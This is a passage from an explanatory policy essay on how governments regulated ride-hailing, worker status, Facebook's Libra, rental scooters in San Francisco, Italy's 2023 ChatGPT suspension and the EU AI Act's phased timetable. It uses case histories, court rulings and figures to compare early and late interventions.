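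San Francisco's taxi owners were also politically weaker than those elsewhere. In New York, a medallion could sell for over a million dollars, which gave its owner good reason to pay for lobbyists. San Francisco's voters had chosen in 1978 to ban medallion sales and limit ownership to working drivers, with one medallion each.

### California, 2010 to 2013

Uber launched as UberCab in July 2010 with ten drivers. It sent licensed limousines and charged about 50% more than a taxi. In October the city's transport agency and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that licenses limousines, each ordered it to stop. According to VentureBeat, they objected, among other things, that it lacked a carrier permit and charged by the mile. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Flores Dewey and Rayle found no evidence that the CPUC tried to enforce its order.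 Uber had a reasonable defence at this stage, since every driver held a state licence.

In 2012, two other start-ups, Sidecar and Lyft, went further by letting ordinary people carry passengers in their own cars. Their executives had studied the rules and concluded that the business could not survive under the taxi or limousine code, so they relied on an exemption for carpools. California let people share a ride to work without a permit if the trip was incidental to the driver's own journey and the driver was not trying to make a profit. Sidecar therefore made passengers enter a destination, and both companies asked for a "donation" instead of a fare. CPUC officials laughed at the argument that these rides were carpools.

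Uber first responded by visiting the CPUC and demanding that it shut Lyft down. Uber warned that it would compete if the CPUC did not, and in July 2012 it added a cheaper service called UberX, which later took on unlicensed drivers too. That August the CPUC ordered Lyft and Sidecar to stop, threatening fines of up to $5,000 or three months in jail for each day they continued. Both companies ignored the order, and Sidecar raised $10 million from investors in October. In November the CPUC fined all three companies $20,000 each for failing to show that they carried insurance, test drivers for drugs or enrol them in a state scheme that reports new driving offences (CPUC (2012)).

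Two elected or politically appointed officials then overruled the regulators. Mayor Ed Lee wanted San Francisco to be known for its technology companies, and kept the city's transport agency from claiming authority over the new services. Taxi owners who complained to Christiane Hayashi, the city's taxi regulator, remember her replying dozens of times that the problem was in "Room 200", the mayor's office. Michael Peevey, the president of the CPUC, had tried Uber on his daughter's recommendation and found it wonderful. He took the matter away from his head of enforcement and gave it to a policy director who had once driven a cab and had a low opinion of the taxi industry.

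In January 2013 the companies agreed to prove that they had insurance and to check drivers' records. In return, the CPUC suspended its orders and fines while it wrote new rules, as The Next Web's *Uber enters an operating agreement with California regulators* (2013) reported. The commissioners adopted those rules unanimously on 19 September 2013, in about half the usual time.

The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) rejected nearly every legal argument the companies had made. Uber had claimed to be a software firm, not a carrier, but the commissioners replied that it did the work of a limousine company's dispatch office and took a share of the fare. They also counted the donations as payment, relying on a 1965 ruling about a skating arena owner who wanted to drive customers there free of charge. Under that ruling, the business he would gain from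 the rides counted as payment.

But the commissioners also defined prearranged rides in a way that suited the companies very well. California cities regulate taxis, while the CPUC regulates cars that passengers arrange in advance. The CPUC set no minimum notice for a ride to count as prearranged, although Washington State required at least 15 minutes and an international association of transport regulators had proposed 30. It reasoned that a passenger had arranged a ride in advance by downloading the app, accepting its terms and entering a location. The state, not the cities, therefore regulated even a car that arrived three minutes after a passenger requested it.

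### What each side got

The new category, the "transportation network company", was defined as a business that uses an app to connect passengers with drivers in their own cars. One state permit covered the whole company. The company checked its own drivers, and it could add as many as it liked and set its own prices. Uber announced that its main business could "continue without change" (Uber's *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013)).

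The state required companies to carry insurance of $1 million per incident, check drivers' criminal records going back seven years, put vehicles through a 19-point inspection and pay a fee of a third of one percent of revenue. It could revoke permits, and it was entitled to yearly reports of every ride requested, by postcode, including those that drivers turned down. If the companies had complied promptly, the CPUC would have known more about ride-hailing than any city knew about its taxis.

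The city and the taxi owners got very little. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Memo to Supervisor Mar* (2014) lists 1,976 taxis in the city and an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 app drivers. Taxi drivers had to submit fingerprints, attend four days of taxi school and pass two exams. Taxi firms had to provide insurance for injured drivers, carry disabled passengers under a city programme and get permission to change their fares. None of these rules applied to the app companies or their drivers. San Francisco and its airport had 20 staff to police taxis, while the CPUC had 29 to police all the app companies and limousines in California. Hansu Kim, who ran a San Francisco taxi company, told the commissioners before their vote that ride-hailing was a commercial business and "the rules for commercial vehicles need to apply" (Associated Press' *California adopts car-sharing service regulations*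 (2013)).

The insurance had to cover drivers "while they are providing TNC services", but it was unclear whether that included waiting for a request. On New Year's Eve 2013, an UberX driver who was logged in but had no passenger hit and killed six-year-old Sophia Liu. The policy did not cover the accident. In 2014, California's legislature extended the requirement to any time the app is open. The companies were also slow to hand over the ride reports, and in July 2015 Uber was fined $7.3 million for withholding them.

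By then the average San Francisco taxi was making 504 trips a month, down from 1,424 in 2012. Dubal argues in *Rule-Making as Structural Violence* that California's regulators remade the economics of city transport around the world by refusing to enforce existing laws. By July 2015, 22 states had adopted rules modelled on California's.

### Riders as lobbyists

Pollman and Barry (2017) named this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. A regulatory entrepreneur runs a business that needs a change in the law and makes that change part of the business plan. The usual tactics are to operate in a legal grey area, grow "too big to ban" and enlist users as political supporters.

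In a statement Uber published in April 2013, its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, wrote that if a competitor ran an unlicensed service for 30 days without direct enforcement, Uber would treat that as "tacit approval" and start one too. Uber would therefore treat a month's delay as permission, even if the agency had spent that month consulting its lawyers. Once a service was running, more drivers meant shorter waits, which attracted more riders and in turn more drivers, so each month without enforcement made the service better and harder to take away.

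The apps also helped Uber and Lyft organize their passengers. They had an email address for every passenger, while taxi companies did not know who hailed their cabs. Their first petition in California gathered only about 6,000 names. Uber and Lyft also hired a former chief of staff to the governor and a former CPUC commissioner.

Finally, the companies took the question to state governments. Taxi owners are often powerful in city politics but seldom have much influence at the state level. A state can also override its cities' rules, which is known as preemption, so one state law spares a company from negotiating with hundreds of city councils. By 2017, the National League of Cities counted 37 states that had limited their cities' power over ride-hailing.

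Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, studied the regulation of Uber across American cities, legislatures and courts. They found that legislators rarely repealed the taxi rules. Uber successfully disregarded them, and governments then wrote a separate set for it alongside the old one. They call this "challenger capture" because the new industry, rather than the established one, got its way. They doubt that riders and drivers had much independent power. Uber spoke for both when it suited the company, and drivers, who gained less from the arrangement, had to turn to the courts.

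Culpepper and Thelen (2020), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, put more weight on the riders. They argue that politicians defer to companies through which very many people get goods and services, less because of lobbying than because they expect trouble from voters who have built the service into their daily lives. A company can benefit from this well before it has a monopoly, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's summary of the work. The alliance between a company and its users weakens when a scandal leads people to think about the company as citizens rather than as customers.

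San Francisco fits neither account perfectly. Flores Dewey and Rayle point out that the companies were still doing little lobbying in 2012, and that without Lee and Peevey the regulators would probably have gone on issuing fines. Both men supported the services because they liked them. *Uber Über Regulation?*, a comparison of the 40 largest American cities, found that 77.5% approved the new companies, and that regulators seemed to prefer them to the taxi firms even where those were well organized. Some regulators who look captured may simply have agreed with the companies. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), a legal scholar's reply to Pollman and Barry, goes further and finds "overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback" in such conduct. That defence is strongest where the authorities can still say no after hearing the feedback, and their ability to do so varied greatly from place to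 place.

### New York's two attempts at a cap

New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission licensed every driver and every car for hire, including Uber's. When Uber began sending yellow taxis through its app in 2012, the commission threatened the licences of the drivers involved, and Uber backed down almost immediately.

By March 2015, 14,088 Uber cars were working in New York City, more than the 13,587 yellow taxis. Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a temporary limit on new vehicles while the city studied their effect on traffic. Uber added a "De Blasio" view to its app that showed New Yorkers the 25-minute waits Uber said the cap would cause. Governor Andrew Cuomo opposed the cap, and the mayor withdrew it within a week. In exchange, Uber agreed to supply data for the traffic study.

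The study, published in January 2016, attributed congestion mainly to deliveries, construction and growth in population and tourism. App rides had largely replaced taxi rides in the busiest parts of Manhattan. The mayor had been right to want a study, and the evidence he had in 2015 would not have justified a long-term cap, although people usually say the city lost its nerve.

Two and a half years later, New York had more than 100,000 vehicles for hire, up from about 63,000 in 2015. The price of a medallion had fallen from over $1 million to under $200,000, which ruined many drivers who had borrowed to buy one, and several drivers had killed themselves. In August 2018 the City Council voted 39 to 6 to stop issuing new licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars, and the city later extended the freeze. Uber appealed to its riders again, but this time groups representing its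 drivers supported the freeze, because every additional car took fares from those already working.

The city also set a minimum payment for each trip, which it could not have calculated without the companies' records. From February 2019 a driver had to receive at least

(miles × $0.631 + minutes × $0.287) ÷ 0.58

for the trip. The figure of 0.58 was the share of working time that drivers spent with a passenger in the car. Dividing by it pays them for the time they spend waiting. A trip of 7.5 miles that takes 30 minutes comes to about $23. If a company takes on so many drivers that they sit idle for longer, the share falls and the minimum goes up. The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich had used the city's data to estimate that 85% of drivers were earning less than the proposed standard. Uber and Lyft responded by stopping recruitment and locking drivers out of the app at quiet times,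 so part of the gain in pay came at the cost of the freedom to work whenever one liked.

The freeze came too late to shrink the fleet. In 2019 the city found that app cars made up nearly 30% of traffic in the core of Manhattan and drove empty about 41% of the time. The freeze also made existing licences valuable to their holders, much as the medallion system had.

### Austin and the Texas legislature

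In December 2015, Austin, Texas, decided to require fingerprints from ride-hailing drivers, as it already did from taxi drivers. Officials thought fingerprints were harder to fake than names. Uber and Lyft replied that their own checks were adequate and that fingerprinting discouraged part-time drivers. They also said that police databases contain many arrests that never led to a conviction, and that these count against black and Hispanic applicants in particular.

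The companies gathered enough signatures to force a referendum and spent more than $8 million on it. They lost by 56% to 44% on 7 May 2016 and switched off their apps in the city two days later.

Their departure gives a rare measure of how much people depended on them. Within weeks, several smaller services that fingerprinted their drivers moved in, including RideAustin, a local non-profit. When Robert Hampshire and colleagues surveyed former Uber and Lyft users, roughly two in five had switched to another app for the kind of trip they used to make. About as many were using their own car, and very few had switched to public transport. Riders wanted ride-hailing, but were less attached to Uber and Lyft than the companies had assumed. However, RideAustin and its competitors had the advantage of entering a city with many trained drivers and customers who already knew how to use such an app.

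In May 2017 the Texas legislature overruled Austin by giving the state sole authority over ride-hailing, and it did not require drivers to be fingerprinted. Uber and Lyft returned on the day the governor signed the law, and the local services soon lost most of their customers. Austin's rule had lasted about a year, even though the city had acted fairly early and with its voters' support.

### London and Denmark

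In September 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence. It objected to how Uber reported serious crimes, vetted drivers and explained its Greyball software. Uber had used Greyball in some cities to show officials a false version of the app so that they couldn't book a car and catch the driver. Uber had about 3.5 million users and 40,000 drivers in London, and more than 800,000 people signed its petition against the decision.

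Uber could keep operating while it appealed. In court in June 2018, it conceded that the refusal had been justified and said it had since changed, for example by reporting crimes directly to the police. The magistrate gave it a 15-month licence. The authority refused a second time in November 2019, after finding that unauthorized drivers had put their photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Another court granted an 18-month licence in 2020, and the authority granted a 30-month licence in 2022. The short licences worked better than the refusals because Uber had to prove at regular intervals that it had fixed particular faults, and the authority did not have to ask a court to take away a service that millions of people used.

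Denmark was less accommodating. Uber opened in Copenhagen in November 2014 with drivers who had no taxi permits. The authorities reported it to the police almost immediately, and courts began to fine drivers in 2016. In early 2017 the government presented a taxi law that required meters and seat sensors in every car. Uber closed its Danish service that April, when it had around 2,000 drivers and 300,000 users there. The same reform phased out the limit on the number of taxis, which was the rule that most obviously protected existing firms, but kept the rules on equipment and permits. Uber came back in 2025, working with licensed Danish taxis.

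Danes went without Uber for almost eight years and arguably got only a taxi app in the end. Denmark also never had many drivers who relied for their living on a service the courts considered illegal, which made the law easier to apply. In *Regulating Uber*, Thelen (2018) compares the United States, Germany and Sweden and finds that Uber's arrival set off a different conflict in each, depending on who already had a stake in the taxi trade. In Sweden, where the taxi market was already open, the argument was largely about tax.

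Cities that moved early did not consistently do better. Austin acted within about two years of the apps' arrival and lost its rules, while New York City waited seven years and largely kept its own. New York City licensed the vehicles, and the state did not take that power away. In 2012, San Francisco's officials knew exactly which rules the companies were breaking, but they did not know whether the mayor would support them.

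### The case for the companies

Taxi regulation had come to serve passengers poorly. The caps on taxi numbers protected medallion owners, and many of the people they hurt most had little political influence. In Los Angeles, Anne Brown, then a researcher at UCLA, sent riders to request the same trips. Black riders were 73% more likely than white riders to have a taxi driver cancel on them. The gap on Uber and Lyft was smaller, at about four percentage points.

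Economists have also tried to estimate how much riders gained. When demand is high, Uber multiplies its prices. It calculates the multiplier precisely but shows riders a rounded figure, so 1.24 becomes 1.2 and 1.26 becomes 1.3. Riders just above and just below a rounding threshold therefore face almost identical conditions but different prices. Peter Cohen and colleagues used data from nearly 50 million sessions to compare how many riders in each group booked, and from this estimated how much people would have been willing to pay. They concluded that UberX was worth $6.8 billion to American riders in 2015 beyond what they paid for it, or about $1.60 for each dollar spent. Uber supplied the data and employed one of the researchers. The method is sound, but it measures what riders would lose if the car were unavailable at that moment, which is more than they would lose in a city that had adapted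 to doing without the service.

The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank that favours free markets, argued that the apps may expand the market by attracting trips that nobody would have made by taxi. Those extra trips benefit the people who make them but slow down everyone else on the road. In San Francisco, Gregory Erhardt and colleagues found that the hours drivers lost to weekday congestion rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and estimated that they would have risen by 22% without ride-hailing. California had asked the companies for the right information in 2013, but the CPUC kept their trip reports confidential, even from the city, so the researchers had to use data that others had collected by repeatedly querying the apps.

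San Francisco could have had most of the benefit without the evasion by issuing many more medallions and requiring taxis to use an app. It began issuing a few hundred more in 2013, but it probably would not have moved that fast without Uber, since the shortage had been public knowledge for at least a decade. Experience with ride-hailing shaped how cities responded to electric scooters a few years later.

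### Who counts as a worker

Uber and Lyft, like most American taxi companies, treated their drivers as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, sick pay or unemployment insurance. Drivers could work when they liked, which many valued, but they were not paid for time spent waiting for passengers.

In December 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled, in a case brought by Barcelona taxi drivers, that Uber provided transport, which member states may regulate, rather than an online service, which EU law largely protects from national licensing. The court reasoned that Uber recruited the drivers, set the maximum fare and had a decisive influence over the conditions of the ride. The California Public Utilities Commission had reached much the same conclusion in 2013. The EU case did not concern employment, but once courts accepted that Uber controlled the service, the company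 found it harder to maintain that it merely introduced independent drivers to passengers.

Britain's Supreme Court took that step in February 2021, in a case two drivers, James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, had started about five years earlier. British law has a category of "worker" between employee and self-employed, with a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Uber's contracts described the drivers as independent businesses. The judges held unanimously that the drivers' status depended on how they worked in practice, not on the contracts, because Parliament had written the law to protect people who have no power to negotiate their terms. Uber fixed the fare and the conditions, penalized drivers who turned down too many requests and kept them from building their own customer base. The court counted drivers as working whenever they were logged in, within their area and willing to take trips.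 Uber gave its 70,000 British drivers worker status the following month, but guaranteed the minimum wage only from the moment they accepted a trip.

California voters decided in November 2020 that ride-hailing drivers could remain independent contractors. In 2018 the state's Supreme Court had adopted a test under which a worker is an employee unless, among other things, the work lies outside the company's usual business. To keep treating its drivers as contractors, Uber therefore had to show that driving passengers was not its usual business. The legislature wrote the test into a law that took effect in January 2020, and that August a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their drivers. The companies threatened to suspend service across the state, but kept operating after an appeals court gave them more time.

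Meanwhile, the companies had put their own law on the ballot. Proposition 22 kept drivers as contractors and gave them some benefits, including guaranteed pay of 120% of the minimum wage for time spent on a trip. The companies and their allies spent over $200 million, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, and sent their message to riders and drivers through the apps. In Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, Thelen described such user loyalty as a power well beyond ordinary lobbying. Proposition 22 passed in November 2020 with 58.6% of the vote. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had estimated that the guarantee would be worth $5.64 an hour after accounting for unpaid waiting and the cost of running a car. Drivers typically earned more than this minimum, though how much more is disputed.

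Proposition 22 also required a seven-eighths majority in the legislature to amend it. California's Supreme Court upheld the law in July 2024. In 2025 the state gave drivers the right to unionize while keeping them contractors, in a deal that also cut some of the insurance the companies had to carry.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive addresses the same issues for its member states. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021, estimating that up to 5.5 million app workers might be wrongly classed as self-employed. Governments argued over it for more than two years. The final version requires each country to presume that someone is an employee where the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides which facts count, so a driver's status may still differ between countries. Companies may not let software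 alone dismiss a worker or close an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, 15 years after Uber opened in Paris, its first European city.

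## Four early interventions: Libra, electric scooters, ChatGPT in Italy and the EU AI Act

Governments sometimes act before people have come to depend on a consumer technology. In 2018 San Francisco cleared rental scooters off its pavements within three months of their arrival. In 2019 finance ministries and central banks held up Libra, Facebook's planned currency, before anyone had used it. In 2023 an order from Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for four weeks. The European Union proposed the AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The results of these interventions differed widely.

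### Libra

On 18 June 2019, Facebook published its plan for a digital currency called Libra. People would keep the currency in a wallet inside Messenger or WhatsApp and send it abroad for almost nothing. Libra was a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer tries to hold its value steady. To do this, the issuer would back every coin with bank deposits and short-term government debt in several currencies. An association in Geneva, whose 28 founding members included Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Uber, would run Libra and hoped to launch it in the first half of 2020.

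Libra had no users, but about 2.4 billion people used Facebook each month. If even a small share of them moved their savings into Libra, banks in some countries could lose deposits, and central banks could lose some of their influence over interest rates. Facebook also had a poor record with personal data, for which the FTC was about to fine it.

The French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, objected on the day of the announcement. In July Jerome Powell, chair of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress that Libra could not go ahead until Facebook had dealt with serious concerns about privacy, money laundering, consumer protection and financial stability. A week later David Marcus, who ran the project at Facebook, promised Congress that the company would wait for regulators' approval. France and Germany publicly opposed Libra in September, and in October a G7 working group concluded that no global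 stablecoin should launch until its backers had resolved the legal risks.

These officials had power over Libra because it needed permissions to operate, although none of them had a law written for stablecoins. Switzerland's financial regulator announced in September that Libra would need a licence as a payment system, with extra requirements like those for banks. In the United States, a company needs state licences to transmit money, and the banks that would exchange Libra for dollars answered to federal supervisors. On 8 October, two senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe in writing that they could expect closer scrutiny of all their payment business if they joined Libra. PayPal had already left, and Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and eBay followed on 11 October, three days before the remaining 21 members signed the association's charter.

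In 2020 the association redesigned the currency, proposing coins that would each track a single national currency, and renamed it Diem. It first sought approval in Switzerland, but moved to the United States in 2021 to concentrate on a dollar coin, according to Central Banking's *Diem confirms sale of stablecoin technology*. In October 2021 five Democratic senators urged Zuckerberg to shut the project down, as The Block's *Diem Association confirms sale of crypto payment network to Silvergate* recounts. In January 2022 the association sold its assets for $182 million to Silvergate, a Californian bank that served cryptocurrency firms, according to DW's *Facebook's crypto project sold amid regulatory pressure*.

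In *Statement by Diem CEO Stuart Levey* (2022), Levey wrote that a senior American regulator had called Diem the best-designed stablecoin project the government had seen, but that talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project "could not move ahead". As chief executive, Levey had an interest in praising the design. Marcus claimed in 2024 that the final objection was political and that officials had conveyed it privately to the banks involved. If that is right, regulators stopped the project after it had met many of their concerns, without issuing a formal refusal that Diem could have challenged in court.

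Libra might have failed anyway. In India, the body that runs the country's mobile payment network let WhatsApp offer payments from November 2020, at first to no more than 20 million people. It raised the limit in steps and removed it at the end of 2024, but WhatsApp still handled only a tiny share of India's mobile payments. Adding payments to a hugely popular messaging app therefore doesn't guarantee that people will use them. But the limits may have caused some of that failure by giving rival apps four years to win customers. Silvergate got little from buying Diem's technology. It wrote off the purchase within a year and began winding down in March 2023, after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that was one of its customers.

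If Libra had worked, it would have mattered most to migrants sending money home, who in 2019 typically paid about 7% in fees on a $200 transfer. Some of them may have paid those fees for longer because regulators stopped it. Stablecoins still spread without Libra. Tether, whose issuer was based offshore and had not sought finance ministers' approval, grew from under $4 billion to nearly $80 billion between Libra's announcement and sale. It mainly served cryptocurrency traders, so it posed less of a threat to national currencies than Libra might have, but regulators knew much less about its reserves than about Libra's.

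The delay did give legislators time. The European Union's rules for stablecoins have applied since June 2024. The United States passed a law in July 2025 that requires publicly traded companies outside finance, such as Meta, to get special approval to issue a stablecoin. Regulators put Libra in serious trouble in about four months, while legislators took five to six years to settle the terms on which something like it would be acceptable.

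### Scooters in San Francisco

In early March 2018, San Francisco's supervisors (its city council members) began work on a law requiring permits for rental scooters because they expected the scooters to arrive soon. Bird, LimeBike (later Lime) and Spin launched the following week, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Opposing California State Assembly Bill 2989 (Flora)* (2018). They left electric scooters on the pavement, where anyone with the app could unlock one for a small fee and leave it wherever the ride ended.

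A former executive of both Uber and Lyft ran Bird, and its chief legal officer, David Estrada, had helped launch Lyft. Estrada argued that starting without lengthy negotiations was better for everyone, "because now we have data". Fortune's *The New Battle Between Cities and Ride Sharing Apps* (2018) also describes how competition pushed scooter companies into cities. LimeBike had promised not to launch in any city without officials' approval, but while it was negotiating with Austin, Bird simply started there, and LimeBike soon followed. Bird said it had gone to San Francisco largely because its rivals were already there.

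Riders took tens of thousands of trips in the first weeks. They also rode on pavements, which was illegal, and left scooters in front of bus stops and stair railings. The city's transport agency received 1,091 complaints in April, and the public works department impounded more than 500 scooters that spring. On 16 April the city attorney, Dennis Herrera, sent all three companies letters ordering them to stop breaking the law. In *San Francisco has no interest in banning electric scooters*, Herrera (2018) pointed to the electric moped rental company Scoot and the bicycle company Jump as firms that had obtained permits and flourished.

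The San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed its scooter law on 24 April by 11 votes to 0. *Transportation, Public Works Codes* (2018) made it a violation to park a shared scooter on a street or pavement without a permit, and let the public works department remove it as a public nuisance. The state regulated Uber's cars, but the city had this narrow power over scooters because they were parked on its own pavements.

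From 4 June, every unpermitted scooter would cost its operator $100 a day, and a company that kept operating without a permit could not get one later, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco announces next steps in regulating shared, powered scooters* (2018). A company that followed Uber's example would therefore have lost its place in the market. All three companies removed their scooters. The city believed there had been roughly 1,250, and Bird's customers sent nearly 30,000 emails in protest, according to BloombergQuint's *Prominent Scooter Startups Locked Out of San Francisco* (2018). By comparison, hundreds of thousands of people had signed a petition supporting Uber in London.

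Twelve companies applied for up to five permits. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA) chose two, Scoot and a small company called Skip, and let each put out 625 scooters from 15 October. The agency could double the total after six months. In *Pilot Powered Scooter Share Permit Program*, its director, Reiskin (2018), cited the city's "past experience regulating shared mobility systems" as a reason for the rules. The agency had adopted general principles for new transport services in July 2017, before any scooters arrived, so it did not have to write its criteria in a hurry. Permit holders also had to share their data, which let officials see where the scooters were in real time. State regulators were still withholding Uber's trip reports from those officials.

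The agency considered how applicants had behaved in the past. SFMTA staff counted 169 impounded scooters against Bird. Lyft and Jump, which Uber had bought that April, were also rejected. Reiskin faulted the rejected applications for, among other things, a poor record of making "users, drivers or contractors" obey the law, and the word "drivers" suggests he meant ride-hailing. Mass Transit's *CA* (2018) reported that a member of the agency's board asked whether it had gone too far by allegedly marking the two companies down for their ride-hailing conduct. The objection has some merit, since Jump had followed the city's rules for bicycles. But if a city ignores a company's past conduct, the company has little reason to behave better with its next product.

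By February 2019 complaints had fallen to 69 a month, according to the SFMTA's *Powered Scooter Share Mid-Pilot Evaluation*. The fleet had also shrunk, to an average of 617 scooters available in the morning, but complaints per scooter were more than 80% lower than in the spring. Winter rain may explain part of the drop. Much of the rest was probably due to the locks both companies had added so that riders could fasten scooters to bicycle racks.

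The low cap limited coverage. Scoot's chief executive, Michael Keating, complained in *Fad or Future?* (Blumgart, 2019) that there were so few scooters that "basically nowhere is being well served right now". A study of Seattle's rental bicycles gave this some support, finding that a fleet of 10,000 reached every neighbourhood, while an earlier system of 500 had favoured the richer and whiter ones. Only 143 people had joined the two San Francisco companies' low-income discount plans. Riders' survey answers suggested that up to 40% of their trips replaced a car journey, although the respondents were self-selected.

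The state could also have overruled the city, as Texas had done to Austin. A bill in California's legislature would have allowed faster scooters and riding on pavements, and the city's supervisors formally opposed it. The version that became law was narrower, but it ended the helmet requirement for adults from January 2019. The SFMTA had already chosen companies partly for their plans to hand out helmets.

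Four of the ten rejected companies eventually operated in San Francisco. Bird entered by buying Scoot in June 2019, and that October the SFMTA gave permits to Spin, Scoot, Lime and Jump, according to its *Past Scooter Permits*. Lime and Spin still operate there, with up to 3,250 scooters each, and Lime alone recorded more than 260,000 trips in October 2025. In May 2026 the agency's board agreed to extend their permits, even though complaints had risen from about 5,000 in 2024 to more than 11,000 in 2025, as KQED's *SF's E-Scooter Complaints Have More Than Doubled* reported. The 2025 total works out to about 0.2 complaints per scooter each month, based on the average fleet, compared with nearly 0.8 in the spring of 2018. The comparison is rough because the city has changed how people report problems.

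### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did nothing to keep out children under 13. OpenAI blocked Italian users and refunded its subscribers there.

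ChatGPT had reached about 100 million monthly users worldwide by January, according to a widely quoted estimate, but OpenAI did not say how many were Italian. The Garante needed no new law because the GDPR lets a data protection authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. It could also act alone because OpenAI had no office in the EU, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office normally leads on cross-border cases.

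On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do for ChatGPT to return. OpenAI met enough of the demands to restore the service on 28 April. It published a privacy notice that people could read before signing up, and gave Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. People could ask OpenAI to erase false statements about them, which the company said it could not yet correct. Italian users had to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent. That month OpenAI also gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. It did not attribute this to Italy, but the timing suggests that the order helped prompt the change.

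These were modest changes. A child could get past the age check by clicking a button, and the Garante left open whether OpenAI had been entitled to train on people's data. But the order got OpenAI to negotiate within days, whereas an ordinary investigation would have taken a year or more.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how ChatGPT's sudden withdrawal affected Italian programmers. Their first analysis, of about 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, found that output in Italy halved over the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians started using software that hid their location. Their later analysis, of more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Four months after ChatGPT's launch, some people had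 started to depend on it, but they could work around its absence or do without it.

In December 2024, after a full investigation, the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open with them about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The company also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period.

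A court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reported. Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judge ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Before the Garante's decision, OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary, which gave Ireland's regulator the leading role. The Garante's strongest power over OpenAI therefore lasted only until the company opened a European office, and OpenAI could decide when and where to open one.

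### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, when hardly any consumers had used a chatbot that could write an essay. The proposal sorted AI systems by intended purpose. It banned a few uses, such as the social scoring of citizens by governments. It classed others as high-risk, including software that ranks job applicants, and required their makers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. It required little of a chatbot's maker beyond ensuring that people knew they were talking to a machine.

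A general-purpose model, which can draft a poem or rank job applicants, has no single intended purpose. EU governments noticed this problem before ChatGPT. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing their negotiations, suggested leaving such systems largely outside the AI Act, and in 2022 France proposed bringing some of them back in. The governments settled their joint position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and left most of the details for later. After ChatGPT made those details urgent, the European Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose models in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy resisted that autumn, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral, and negotiators reached a compromise in December.

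Under the compromise, makers of general-purpose models must document them, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The maker of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years after the proposal, and most of its duties were to apply in stages up to 2027.

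Some of those dates have since moved. Technical bodies had not finished the standards for complying with the high-risk rules, and companies complained about the burden. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. Parliament and the member states failed to agree in April 2026 but reached agreement in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules would have applied, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. With the new dates, given in Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the timetable is as follows.

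| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the original list of prohibited uses |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, and the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on using AI to make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
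| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, education and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The postponed rules are the ones legislators designed in 2021, while those they added after ChatGPT have largely kept to schedule. The risks of hiring tools have been known for years, so lack of information explains little of the delay. Legislators wrote the rules early but still needed standards, trained inspectors and continued political support to apply them.

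The EU AI Act applies to consumer agents mostly through the models they run on. If a company builds its agent on a large general-purpose model, the model's maker has to assess systemic risks, which could include risks from the model acting on its own. The agent's maker must also design it so that people who deal with it directly know it is an AI system, presumably including a restaurant owner it phones. The Act's bans on manipulating people and exploiting their vulnerabilities also apply.

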